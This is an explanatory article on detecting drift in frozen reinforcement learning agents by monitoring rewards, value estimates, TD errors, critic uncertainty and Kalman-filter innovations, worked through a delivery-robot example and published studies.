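# Monitoring reinforcement learning agents through value estimates and state estimates instead of rewards

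## What a monitor of a working agent can watch

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the situation changes, and a number called the reward scores the step. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in the long run. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots, and dividing capacity in mobile networks.

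Training often stops before an agent is deployed. A self-driving car cannot try out new manoeuvres with a passenger inside, and an automatic insulin pump cannot experiment on the patient. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) study a fixed, trained agent that keeps running while its surroundings may change. Greenberg describes the sequence as "train -> freeze -> test -> go to production" in a summary for general readers. A frozen agent's rule for choosing actions does not change while people use it.

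A frozen agent cannot adjust when the weather turns unfamiliar, the brakes wear down or the route enters a district it was not trained on, so a separate program, called a monitor, has to catch the failure. The monitor reads a signal from the running system, compares it with reference data recorded while the agent performed well, and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. A human driver may then take the wheel, or the developers may halt the system and look for the fault. *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Brik and Ksentini) describes a design for mobile networks in which the alarm hands control to a simple rule-based policy and starts retraining on recent data.

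Training an agent may take millions of episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task. But Greenberg and Mannor point out that a monitor often has to detect a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure before a single episode ends.

### States, rewards and values

A delivery robot in a corridor illustrates the terms. The robot is n cells from its dock. At each step it tries to move one cell closer and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise it stays where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the dock.

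The state, s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the number n. The observation, o, is the sensors' output. It follows a distribution p(o | s) because a range sensor may be off by a cell. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. An agent without direct access to the state has to choose actions based on its observations instead. The robot's policy is to always drive forward.

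The return is the sum of the rewards still to come,

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the robot γ = 1, so the return is minus the number of steps it takes to get home.

The value of a state is the return to expect from it under the current policy: V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]. For the robot it follows from one line of bookkeeping. A step costs 1; afterwards the robot is at n − 1 with probability 0.9 and still at n with probability 0.1:

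V(n) = −1 + 0.9 V(n−1) + 0.1 V(n)

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 0.9 gives V(n) = V(n−1) − 1/0.9. Since V(0) = 0 at the dock, V(n) = −n/0.9. Ten cells away, V(10) is about −11.1, so the robot needs a little over eleven steps on average.

A related quantity, Q(s, a) = E[G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a], is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the usual policy. If the robot could also wait for a step, Q(10, wait) would be −1 + V(10), or about −12.1, compared with −11.1 for driving forward.

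In most tasks nobody can solve for V by hand. A learned function called the critic, usually a neural network, approximates it, and its outputs are the agent's value estimates. Training corrects the critic by means of the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. It measures how far one step of experience departs from the critic's prediction. When the robot moves, δ = −1 + V(9) − V(10), about +0.11: slightly better than expected, since the prediction allowed for a stall. When the robot stalls, δ = −1. The average is 0.9 × 0.11 − 0.1 × 1 = 0. An accurate critic has TD errors that cancel out in this way for as long as conditions stay as they were in training.

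All of this assumes that the agent knows the state, which real agents rarely do. They work from a state estimate, their best guess at the true situation given the observations and actions so far. A full state estimate gives a probability for every possible state, p(s_t | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1}). Suppose the robot is certainly at cell 10 and drives forward. Before any new reading, the estimate gives cell 9 a probability of 0.9 and cell 10 a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the range sensor is right eight times in ten and otherwise errs by one cell, equally often in each direction, and that it now reads 10. Cell 9 gets the weight 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and cell 10 gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability is still about 53 per cent that the robot moved and 47 per cent that it stalled. The difference between the actual reading, 10, and the average reading expected beforehand, 9.1, is called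 the innovation, and engineers have their own ways of testing it.

### Where drift comes from

Drift is a lasting change, sudden or gradual, in the process that produces a monitored signal. Where that change begins matters a good deal for which signals it reaches. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of an agent's work into factors:

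p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, these are the state (a separate source only at the start of an episode), the sensors, the action the machine actually carries out, the world's response, and the reward rule. On this definition, a shift is a difference in the whole joint distribution, and it requires a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind the factors. The corridor has an example of each.

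| Where the change enters | What it could be for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | Parcels now wait 15 cells from the dock instead of 10 |
| Sensors | A knock shifts every range reading by two cells |
| The agent's own computer | Engineers compress the policy to fit a cheaper chip, and it now sometimes picks "wait" |
| Response of the world | Worn wheels cut the chance of a successful move from 0.9 to 0.6 |
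| Reward rule | The operator doubles the charge per step |

The formalism usually counts motors and wheels as part of the environment, because the policy cannot change them at will, and counts only the machinery that turns the policy into action choices as the agent. Worn wheels are therefore a change in the environment, although in everyday terms they are a fault in the agent's hardware. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing agents under disturbance, adds two more kinds of change: delays between sensing and acting, and changes of scene such as new objects, viewpoints or instructions.

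Observations can change at every step without a shift in the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that advance one cell per step under a fixed rule. If the obstacles begin to move two cells per step, the dynamics have shifted.

Wibowo and colleagues also leave out changes that come from learning. If continued training changes the policy's parameters, and with them the states the agent visits and the rewards it earns, they treat this as ordinary learning. A monitor still has to account for these changes, because its reference data describe the old policy and become outdated whether the new one is better or worse. Ameur and colleagues instead define drift in a deployed agent as an unintended shift in its learned policy or value function that degrades performance. Read literally, that definition excludes frozen agents, because their policy and value function don't change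 after training and only the fit between those functions and the world can deteriorate.

A policy can fail completely when its observations change. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a simulated walking robot with a constant offset added to one entry of its observations, as might happen to a joint sensor after a hard impact. The policies lost the ability to walk and did not recover it with learning switched off. In a second experiment, the offset grew linearly to simulate a gradual fault. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tests a change in the observation mechanism or in the implementation of the policy, so sensor faults seem to get less attention than they deserve.

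The average return can also show that something has changed without showing what. In the table, a robot with sound wheels and parcels 15 cells away has an average return of −15/0.9, or −16.7. A robot with worn wheels and parcels 10 cells away has the same average return, −10/0.6, but only this robot needs repair.

Observations can be just as ambiguous. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70 per cent of the time in both periods, so observations alone can't reveal the change until the agent moves and the image moves in the wrong direction. They leave the question of how to find the source of a shift from recorded data to future research.

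### False alarms and delay

Every signal fluctuates, even when nothing is wrong. In normal operation the robot stalls on one step in ten, and sometimes three times in a row. A monitor that reacts to every such run will raise false alarms, but waiting for certainty delays the detection of real faults.

A good monitor has a low false alarm rate, which is the probability that it raises an alarm within a stated period when nothing has changed, and a short detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm it causes. Greenberg and Mannor set the false alarm rate at 5 per cent per 50 episodes in one of their simulated tasks.

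Statisticians often express the first quantity differently. If the moment of change is unknown and has no probabilities assigned to it, "the probability of a false alarm" has no clear meaning, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. Statisticians usually use the mean time to a false alarm instead, and call its reciprocal the false alarm rate. If false alarms come at a steady pace, a 5 per cent chance per 50 episodes is equivalent to about one false alarm every 975 episodes.

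Delay can also be defined in different ways, because it depends on when the change happens and on what the monitor had recorded by then. Lorden's criterion takes the worst case over both, while Pollak's is less pessimistic and takes it only over the time of the change.

The standard tool for trading delay against false alarms is the CUSUM test (for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running sum of evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, write it as

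W_n = max(W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n), 0), with W_0 = 0 and an alarm once W_n ≥ b

where ℓ(x) = log f₁(x)/f₀(x) compares how likely the new observation is after the change (f₁) and before it (f₀). An observation typical of the changed process pushes the sum up, and a normal one pulls it down. The floor at zero prevents a long good spell from building up credit that would later hide a fault. The older Shewhart chart judges each observation by itself and forgets the rest, which costs it dearly when the change is small.

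Suppose the robot's operator wants to catch a drop in the chance of a successful move from 0.9 to 0.6. A stall then adds log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 to the sum, and a move subtracts 0.41. While the wheels are sound, the sum loses 0.23 per step on average and stays near zero. Once the wheels slip, it gains 0.31 per step on average. With the threshold b at 6.9, five stalls in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

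The threshold decides everything else. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th sample, against a standard deviation of 1, a change too small to see in a plot. With b = 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 samples after the change. With b = 1 it would react sooner, but it also raises a false alarm at sample 112. (This is a single simulated run, so the 60 is no average.)

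There is a limit to what any monitor can achieve here. When false alarms are rare, no procedure with false alarm rate α can bring the average delay, on Pollak's criterion, much below

|log α| / D(f₁‖f₀)

and CUSUM comes close to that bound on Lorden's criterion as well. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ℓ after the change, and it measures how different the two processes are. For the robot D = 0.31. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps, or about one in 90 trips, the delay is about 22 steps, somewhat more than one trip on bad wheels. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 steps adds only about seven steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm. The size of the fault matters far more. If the chance of moving slips only to 0.8, D falls to 0.044 and the delay rises to about 156 steps, or some twelve trips. So the choice of signal comes first: a signal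 in which the fault shows up strongly gains more than any tuning of the threshold.

These results assume independent observations and a known f₁. The corridor was built to satisfy both conditions, but rewards in realistic tasks do not satisfy them. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations between rewards that last for hundreds of steps. They also object that CUSUM requires the size of the change in advance, which an operator seldom knows. Their test weights each time step according to the covariance of the recorded rewards.

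A simpler monitor would run an ordinary significance test on recent data and repeat it at intervals. Here false alarms multiply. If one test has probability a of a false alarm, k independent tests have probability

1 − (1 − a)^k

of producing at least one. With a = 0.05 and k = 20 that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 0.64. A test that looks respectable on its own will, after twenty rounds, more likely than not have raised an alarm about nothing. Twenty rounds is also very few: in their pendulum-balancing task Greenberg and Mannor test twenty times per episode.

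The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, runs each test at a/k, here 0.0025, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. But successive tests share most of their data and tend to raise false alarms together, so the true rate is far below 5 per cent, and the monitor misses real faults that a looser threshold would catch. Greenberg and Mannor instead set their threshold by resampling whole recorded episodes, which preserves the correlations within each episode.

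### The choice of signal

A monitor can watch the agent's rewards, its value estimates and its state estimates, and the worn wheels show up differently in each. The reward is still −1 at every step, so the rewards show the damage only in the return of a whole trip, which drops from −11.1 to −16.7 on average. A frozen critic still estimates V(10) as −11.1, but its TD errors now average −0.33 instead of zero. After each step, the robot is on average 0.3 cells farther from the dock than a state estimator with the old odds would predict.

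An operator can combine signals. Ameur and colleagues add up measures of network performance, of states and actions, and of the agent's uncertainty, each with a weight of one third. Someone still has to decide how much each signal should count, based on its speed, its relevance to harm, whether the operator can access it, and how far the operator can trust it.

The usual argument against monitoring rewards is that it is slower than monitoring other signals. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) reports that, over 168 trials, a monitor of the interaction stream (the observations and actions that an outsider can record) had a median delay of 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for a monitor of rewards. This comparison is fair only if both monitors have the same false alarm rate. The experiments used an alarm threshold of three standard deviations for every signal, which does not guarantee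 equal rates.

A fast alarm may also be irrelevant. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) notes, in discussing monitors for robots, that unusual inputs need not cause failure. An operator gains nothing by stopping the delivery robot just because someone repainted the corridor. Rewards are more relevant here, provided that the reward rule measures what people care about.

What a monitor can watch varies between deployments. Value estimates are internal to the agent, and a customer who bought a robot may have no way to read them. Rewards may require sensors or human judgement that were available only during training.

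It is harder to know whether the signals can be trusted, because the agent computes two of the three. If the range sensor jams at 3 while the robot is ten cells away, a critic that accepts the reading as correct will keep estimating −3.3. The fault would show up in the rewards as the trip grew longer, unless the program that computes them and decides when the trip is over reads the same sensor.

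## The case for watching the agent's value estimates

People monitor value estimates in the hope of detecting trouble before it appears in the rewards. The critic makes a new prediction at every step, and it can use anything in the agent's input that is relevant to the outcome, such as distance, speed or a low battery. If the critic learned in training that a certain kind of situation ends badly, its value estimate falls when the agent enters one, possibly long before the bad rewards arrive.

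The difference is largest when rewards are sparse. Suppose the delivery robot earns +1 for reaching the dock and nothing before that, with a discount factor of 0.95. The rewards during the trip are then the same whether the wheels are sound or worn. The value rises from 0.60 ten cells from the dock to 0.99 one cell away, and it rises only when the robot moves.

An operator without values has to wait for returns, which arrive once per episode and fluctuate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored the returns of two simulated agents, one of which sends messages to guide the other to a target. After a change in the reward rule, their detector took 251 episodes on average to raise an alarm, or about 6,300 steps. It had already raised about 11 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change. The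 same statistical test on unprocessed returns caught the change in only one run out of three. (These agents were still learning, so their returns were probably harder to monitor than those of a frozen agent.)

### Four signals from one critic

"Monitoring the value" can mean four different things, and they react to different faults.

The simplest signal is the raw value, V(s). In normal operation, it climbs from −11.1 to 0 on every trip, so a low value may only mean that the trip has just begun. A monitor therefore has to compare values from similar points in different trips, such as the first value of each trip.

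The change in value from one step to the next, ΔV = V(s′) − V(s), removes most of this variation. In the corridor, ΔV is +1.11 when the robot moves and 0 when it stalls, wherever the robot is, and it averages +1.0 while the wheels are sound. *Non-stationarity Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Monitoring* (Hussein, Keshk and Hussein, 2024) describes a monitor built on this signal. It uses statistical hypothesis tests to detect shifts in the distribution of ΔV, or of the corresponding change in Q. In three benchmark tasks, the method detected changes in the dynamics introduced at different magnitudes and speeds. The signal also helped identify which set of conditions the agent was working in, with up to 88 per cent accuracy.

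Monitoring ΔV is attractive because it requires only the critic, not the rewards or a model of the environment. Hussein and colleagues point out that most earlier detectors need such a model, which is hard to build when there are many states and actions.

The TD error does need them. It is related to the change in value by

ΔV = δ − r + (1 − γ) V(s′)

In the corridor, γ = 1 and the reward is always −1, so ΔV and the TD error δ differ by a constant, and tests on them would raise the same alarms. In most tasks, however, rewards vary. When an agent collects a large reward that the critic had predicted, the value drops by about the same amount because it no longer includes that reward. Such drops add noise to ΔV but not to δ, where the reward cancels the drop.

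A monitor can also track how uncertain the value is. One way is to train several critics from different random starting points and measure how much their estimates differ. The critics tend to agree in situations that were common in training and disagree elsewhere. Another way is to train a distributional critic, which predicts the whole distribution of the return instead of its average, and watch the width of that distribution.

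### What moves the TD error

An accurate critic satisfies V(s) = E[r + γV(s′) | s], so the mean TD error is zero in every state, whatever happened earlier. Successive TD errors are therefore uncorrelated, whereas rewards in Greenberg and Mannor's running robot stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. This makes TD errors closer than rewards to the independent data that CUSUM assumes.

Now let conditions change while the critic stays frozen. Write E for averages under the old conditions and E* for averages under the new ones. Subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves

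E*[δ | s] = (E*[r | s] − E[r | s]) + γ (E*[V(s′) | s] − E[V(s′) | s])

The mean TD error is therefore the change in expected reward plus the discounted change in the expected value of the next state. If only the dynamics change and the step's expected reward stays the same, only the value term remains. For the worn wheels, the chance of gaining 1.11 in value falls by 0.3, so the mean TD error is −0.33.

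Faults in the choice of actions also affect the TD error. For a given action, the mean TD error is E[δ | s, a] = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse that action is than following the usual policy. Each time a badly compressed policy picks "wait", the robot's TD error is −12.1 + 11.1 = −1.

A related method keeps the two parts of the sum separate. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses an agent with a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and the next reward. The monitor tracks the prediction error of each and raises an alarm when either error is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. The paper tracks both because reward errors may be sparse or late, while observation errors do not show whether the change affects performance. The TD error partly solves this problem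 with a single number, because it weights an unexpected next state by its effect on the estimated value, but the reward and next-state parts can cancel when they are added.

All of this assumes an accurate critic, but real critics only approximate the true values. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) describes a way to check the accuracy while the agent is still learning. The monitor reconstructs the transition probabilities and rewards from recorded steps, calculates the values they imply, and estimates the bias and variance caused by limited data. In the paper's example, a fictional police department learns where to send its night patrols, and the monitor accepts the values once the bias is below 5 per cent and the standard deviation below 2 per cent in all 18 states. The method needs access to the policy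 and at least one visit to every combination of state and action, which rules out most large tasks.

A monitor can also work with an imperfect critic, provided that it knows what the critic's errors normally look like. Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023), in *DeepADMR*, took this route for a radio network whose nodes move about and pass on each other's messages without a central station. A learned policy on each node decides whether to send a packet to one neighbour or broadcast it to all. The monitor first records TD errors while the network runs normally. During use, it measures how far each new TD error lies from its nearest neighbours in the recorded set, and works out p, the proportion of normal errors that lie at least as far out. It then updates a running sum:

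g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + log(α/p_t))

With α = 0.05, an unusual error with p = 0.005 adds 2.3 to the sum, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 subtracts 2.3. On normal data the sum loses about 2 per step on average and so stays near zero. This is CUSUM without the need to specify f₁, the distribution after the change, so it addresses Greenberg and Mannor's objection that an operator seldom knows the size of the fault in advance. The TD errors do not have to average zero, because the test compares them only with earlier TD errors.

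Yahja and colleagues trained the policy on a network of 12 nodes without interference. They then placed a jammer near the transmitting node, which prevented the node from receiving acknowledgements, and separately enlarged the network to 50 nodes. In both cases, the TD errors deviated persistently from the recorded ones, and the running sum showed the change.

The jamming test is weaker evidence for monitoring values than it looks, because a plain reward monitor might have done as well. A node's reward includes a penalty for every unacknowledged packet, so jamming lowers the reward at the same step. Yahja and colleagues did not test a reward monitor. The original policy was trained with rewards for every node along a successful route, which a node in the field cannot observe, so they had to retrain it with rewards that each node can calculate from its own acknowledgements.

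### The worn wheels, step by step

The delivery robot example shows how much time a value monitor can save. When the wheels are sound, the robot's TD errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.33. Wear shifts the mean to −0.33.

Suppose a monitor adds up the TD errors and raises an alarm when the sum is three standard deviations below zero. In normal operation, the sum over k steps has a standard deviation of 0.33√k. With worn wheels, the sum averages −0.33k. This average reaches the alarm threshold when 0.33k = 3 × 0.33√k, or after 9 steps.

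A monitor of returns can use only the length of the trip. With sound wheels, a trip takes 11.1 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1.11, so the three-sigma limit is 14.4 steps. If the robot is not home by step 15, the monitor raises the alarm at that step.

Comparing nine steps with fifteen makes the value monitor look better than it is, however, because nine is only where the average sum crosses the limit. The alarm requires at least four stalls in nine steps. By exact calculation, this happens 52 per cent of the time with worn wheels and 0.8 per cent of the time with sound wheels. That false alarm rate is about six times what the usual three-sigma rule suggests, because stalls are rare but large. The check on trip length catches 72 per cent of trips on worn wheels and gives a false alarm on 0.9 per cent of normal trips.

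| | TD errors, checked every nine steps | Length of each trip |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest typical alarm | step 9 | step 15 |
| Chance of catching the fault at the first check | 52% | 72% |
| Average delay if the check repeats | about 17 steps | about 20 steps |
| Steps per false alarm | about 1,100 | about 1,200 |

At nearly equal false alarm rates, the value monitor detects the wear about three steps sooner, assuming the wear begins at the start of a nine-step window or of a trip.

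The gain would be much larger on a long trip. If the parcels are 100 cells from the dock, the limit on trip length moves to step 122, while the check on TD errors still takes nine steps at a time. The trip-length check raises false alarms less often, but by the logarithmic rule for CUSUM, the value monitor would need only about ten extra steps to match that rate. The case for monitoring values instead of returns therefore depends a good deal on episode length, and it is weak if episodes are short.

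Once an episode is over, the advantage in timing has gone. If each TD error is discounted according to its step, the intermediate values cancel and the sum is

δ_0 + γδ_1 + γ²δ_2 + … = G_0 − V(s_0)

The TD errors over a trip add up to the return minus the forecast made at the start. For example, a 17-step trip on worn wheels has ten moves and seven stalls, so its TD errors add up to 10 × 0.11 − 7 = −5.9. The return of −17 minus the forecast of −11.1 is also −5.9.

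Subtracting the forecast distinguishes the sound robot that starts 15 cells out from the worn one that starts 10 cells out, which average returns cannot do. The critic's forecast fully accounts for the longer trip, so the sound robot's TD errors add up to zero on average, while the worn robot's add up to −5.6. An operator who can read the value estimates would know which robot to repair.

### Faults that leave the values unchanged

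A frozen critic is a fixed function of its input, so its output changes only if the input changes. This limits what each signal can reveal. The table covers the corridor's five kinds of change. It gives the spread of a distributional critic as the standard deviation of the return the critic predicts at the start of the trip, and it assumes that a contact switch at the dock ends the trip.

| Condition | First value of the trip | Mean change in value per step | Mean TD error | Predicted spread at the start |
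|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −11.1 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Parcels 15 cells away | −16.7 | +1.0 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Range readings two cells too long | −13.3 | +1.0 until arrival | 0 until arrival, then +2.3 | 1.22 |
| Policy picks "wait" on a fifth of steps | −11.1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 1.11 |
| Worn wheels | −11.1 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 1.11 |
| Charge per step doubled | −11.1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 1.11 |

When the operator doubles the charge, the robot sees the same cells in the same order, and the critic produces the same values. Only the TD error changes, because it includes the reward. A monitor that reads values but not rewards therefore cannot detect a new reward rule when nothing but the rule has changed.

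The sensor fault stays hidden because an offset of two cells lowers every value by the same amount, so it cancels out of the differences between values until the robot reaches the dock. A jammed sensor is easier to detect. If the reading sticks at 3, the value stops rising and every step has a TD error of −1.

Some changes in the dynamics leave the mean TD error unchanged. Suppose a software update makes the robot jump two cells with probability 0.45 and stall otherwise. It still advances 0.9 cells per step on average, so away from the dock the mean TD error is still zero, but its standard deviation rises from 0.33 to 1.11. This is a reason to test the whole distribution of the signal instead of only the mean, as Hussein and colleagues do with the change in value.

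Two changes can also offset each other. If the wheels wear down and the operator cuts the penalty per step from 1 to 0.67, the mean TD error returns to zero.

The most worrying changes are probably those that don't affect value. Value estimates forecast reward, so they miss anything the reward rule omits. For example, if the reward rule includes nothing about people and the robot starts driving on the side of the corridor where people walk, none of the four signals changes.

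### Value functions as failure detectors on robots

An operator can monitor value functions other than the one that trained the agent. The same learning method can forecast any quantity that accumulates over time, such as energy use or the number of bumps against a wall. Researchers call these forecasts general value functions. *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (White, 2015) showed that a robot can learn and update thousands of them at once, in real time, from its own sensor data.

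A monitor that follows thousands of forecasts has to distinguish serious errors from noise. White, Modayil and Sutton proposed a measure for this in 2014, called "unexpected demon error", where a demon is one of the many small learners that each maintain a forecast. It divides a moving average of the recent TD errors by a measure of their spread. Noisy errors average out, so a high score indicates errors that are persistently in one direction. White's thesis uses the measure to adapt a robot's behaviour when its forecasts go wrong.

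The demons continue to learn, which is a drawback for fault detection. If the delivery robot's critic kept learning after the wheels wore down, its value for cell 10 would settle at −16.7, the mean TD error would return to zero, and the alarm would stop although the wheels were still worn. With a frozen critic, the error lasts as long as the fault.

*To Err is Robotic* (2024) applies the TD error to robots that handle objects. A robot may close its gripper on what looks like a handle and end up holding nothing. The value is high before the attempt and low afterwards. Whenever the TD error is negative, meaning that V(s) exceeds r + γV(s′), the robot gives up its current strategy and tries another.

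This rule would be far too sensitive as an alarm for human operators, because the delivery robot has a negative TD error whenever it stalls, which happens on one step in ten even when nothing is wrong. The rule makes sense for a robot that can easily try again, because a false alarm wastes only one attempt. *To Err is Robotic* also plots V(s_t) − k − V(s_{t−k}), which is the sum of k TD errors when every step has a reward of −1. With k = 9, this is the sum that the corridor monitor uses. Adding up several steps makes the signal steady enough for an alarm.

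Both of these methods look forward. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the value function around, so that it estimates what should already have happened by the time the agent reaches a given state. They define a backward return,

Ḡ_t = R_t + γ(S_{t−1}) Ḡ_{t−1}

in which γ depends on the state and is zero wherever counting should start afresh. Their example is a very small drone that moves between four places, one of them a charging station, and uses 2 per cent of its battery to go clockwise and 1 per cent to go the other way. An owner who comes home after weeks away can compare the energy used since the last charge with the amount expected for the drone's present location.

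The same check would work in the corridor. A robot with good wheels takes an average of 6.7 steps to get from cell 10 to cell 4, with a standard deviation of 0.86. With worn wheels the average is 10 steps, almost four standard deviations more. An operator who checks the step counter only once, when the robot reaches cell 4, has a good chance of noticing the fault. The method stores only one number and updates it at each step, so it suits devices with too little memory for a log.

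To estimate the probability of an anomaly, Zhang and colleagues learned the distribution of the backward return, represented by 20 quantiles. They ran the drone for 10,000 normal steps followed by 10,000 faulty ones. In one test, the drone flew clockwise nine-tenths of the time instead of the intended one-tenth. In another, the engine used an extra 2 per cent of battery on half the steps. The estimated probability rose to a high level after each change.

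Results were less clear in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where the estimated probability of an anomaly was above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large variance of the rewards and concede that it makes false alarms more likely. They also say simple heuristics would outperform their method in the tasks they tested. The experiments show that the idea works in principle, and its main benefit is that it saves memory.

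### When the value is uncertain

A monitor of the critic's uncertainty checks whether the agent is in a kind of situation that the critic has learned to assess, so nobody has to specify whether a high or low value is normal.

*Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks* (Stan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the idea on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to balance an upright pole. Stan trained an agent on a pole of length 0.5, using a critic that predicts ten quantiles of the return. He then changed the pole's length and measured the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted return, averaged over the second half of each of 100 episodes. He counted it as a change if this average was more than 0.01 above its value for the original pole.

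| Pole length | Mean spread | Increase over the original pole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.599 | 0.414 |
| 0.45 | 0.186 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 (training) | 0.185 | – |
| 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.000 |
| 1.00 | 2.180 | 1.995 |
| 2.00 | 2.637 | 2.452 |
| 3.00 | 2.195 | 2.009 |
| 10.00 | 1.449 | 1.264 |
| 20.00 | 1.034 | 0.849 |

The spread barely responded to small changes in pole length that did not affect the agent, and rose more than tenfold at a length of 1. Stan concludes that the spread grows as the pole's length gets further from the training length, but his figures support this only up to a length of 2. At 20, forty times the training length, the spread is less than half its peak, so it does not reliably show how much the length has changed.

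The shortest pole shows a different problem, which is that an alarm can lead an operator to stop a working agent. At a length of 0.1, the agent balanced the pole for the full 500 steps in every episode, but the spread was more than three times its normal level. Stan suggests that a very short pole reacts strongly to small pushes, which makes the predictions less certain even though the agent copes.

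It is also unclear how the method would perform as a live monitor. Stan averaged over 100 episodes for each pole length, but an operator may need an answer within tens of episodes. He measured the unmodified pole in one seeded set of episodes, so the results don't give a false alarm rate for the 0.01 threshold.

A more basic limit is that a distributional critic learns how much returns vary under the training conditions. Once it is frozen, its predicted spread is a fixed function of the input, just like its value estimate. At cell 10, it predicts a standard deviation of 1.11 for the robot's return. With worn wheels the true figure is 3.33, but the critic still outputs 1.11 because the input at cell 10 hasn't changed. Disagreement among several critics has the same weakness, since each is frozen too.

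Uncertainty therefore works when a fault takes the agent into unfamiliar states. A long pole, for example, swings in ways the agent seldom met in training. Uncertainty fails when the agent moves through familiar states at the wrong speed. The TD error compares one state with the next, so it is better suited to that kind of fault, but it is less reliable in unfamiliar states, where the critic may be wrong.

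### Learning the values again

Most of these blind spots exist because the critic is frozen. An alternative is to estimate a new value function from recent data and compare it with the old one. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva cite research on offline reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. In that research, the optimal Q-function gives the expected return of an action if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and researchers test whether this function stayed the same throughout the recordings. When they detect a change, they use it to decide which part of the data is still fit for training.

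In the corridor, the estimate of Q(10, forward) would be −11.1 from trips on sound wheels and −16.7 from trips on worn wheels. If the penalty per step doubled, the estimate for sound wheels would be −22.2, so this method detects a new reward rule, which can't be detected from a frozen critic's output.

This method is slow because the operator has to collect enough data after the change, including rewards, to estimate the function again. The delay is acceptable for choosing training data, but a robot with failing brakes needs a faster alarm. The optimal Q-function also depends on the task and not on the agent's own policy, so the test would miss a fault in the policy. For example, if engineers compress the policy and the robot begins to wait for no reason, driving forward from cell 10 is still worth −11.1.

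## The case for watching state estimates

A state estimator predicts what the sensors will read at the next step, and a monitor can check that prediction against the actual reading one step later. If the world has changed or a sensor has failed, the predictions start to differ from the readings. The monitor can detect this without a reward and before the episode ends.

Control engineers have relied on this comparison for more than fifty years. An early description appears in Mehra and Peschon's *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems* (1971). *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covered several families of methods, including statistical tests on innovations and filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures.

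### One cycle of a Kalman filter

The standard estimator is the Kalman filter. It assumes that the state changes linearly and that the noise follows a bell curve, so it can represent its estimate with a mean and a variance instead of a probability for every cell.

The delivery robot has to move a little more smoothly to fit these assumptions. Let it roll about 0.9 cells towards the dock at each step, with a random error of variance 0.018, instead of moving a whole cell or none. Let the range sensor's error have a variance of 0.05. One cycle of the filter then has three stages:

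Predict: x⁻ = x̂ − 0.9 and P⁻ = P + 0.018

Compare: ν = y − x⁻ and S = P⁻ + 0.05

Correct: K = P⁻/S, then x̂ = x⁻ + Kν and P = (1 − K)P⁻

Here x̂ is the estimated distance to the dock, P is the variance of its error, and y is the sensor reading. The minus sign marks a quantity predicted before the reading arrives. The innovation is ν, and S is the variance it should have if the model is right. The gain K sets how far the filter moves its estimate towards the reading.

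Suppose the filter puts the robot at 10 with a variance of 0.022. It then predicts a distance of 9.1 with a variance of 0.04, but the sensor reads 9.7, so the innovation is 0.6. The innovation's expected variance is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3. The gain is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, so the filter moves its estimate up by 0.27 to 9.37. The variance drops back to 0.022.

*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) gives the same cycle for any number of states and sensors, with matrices in place of these numbers. The gain and variances don't depend on the readings, so an engineer can calculate them in advance.

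### Testing the innovations

An innovation of 0.6 is twice its standard deviation. Engineers usually express this as the normalised innovation squared:

ν²/S = 0.36/0.09 = 4.0
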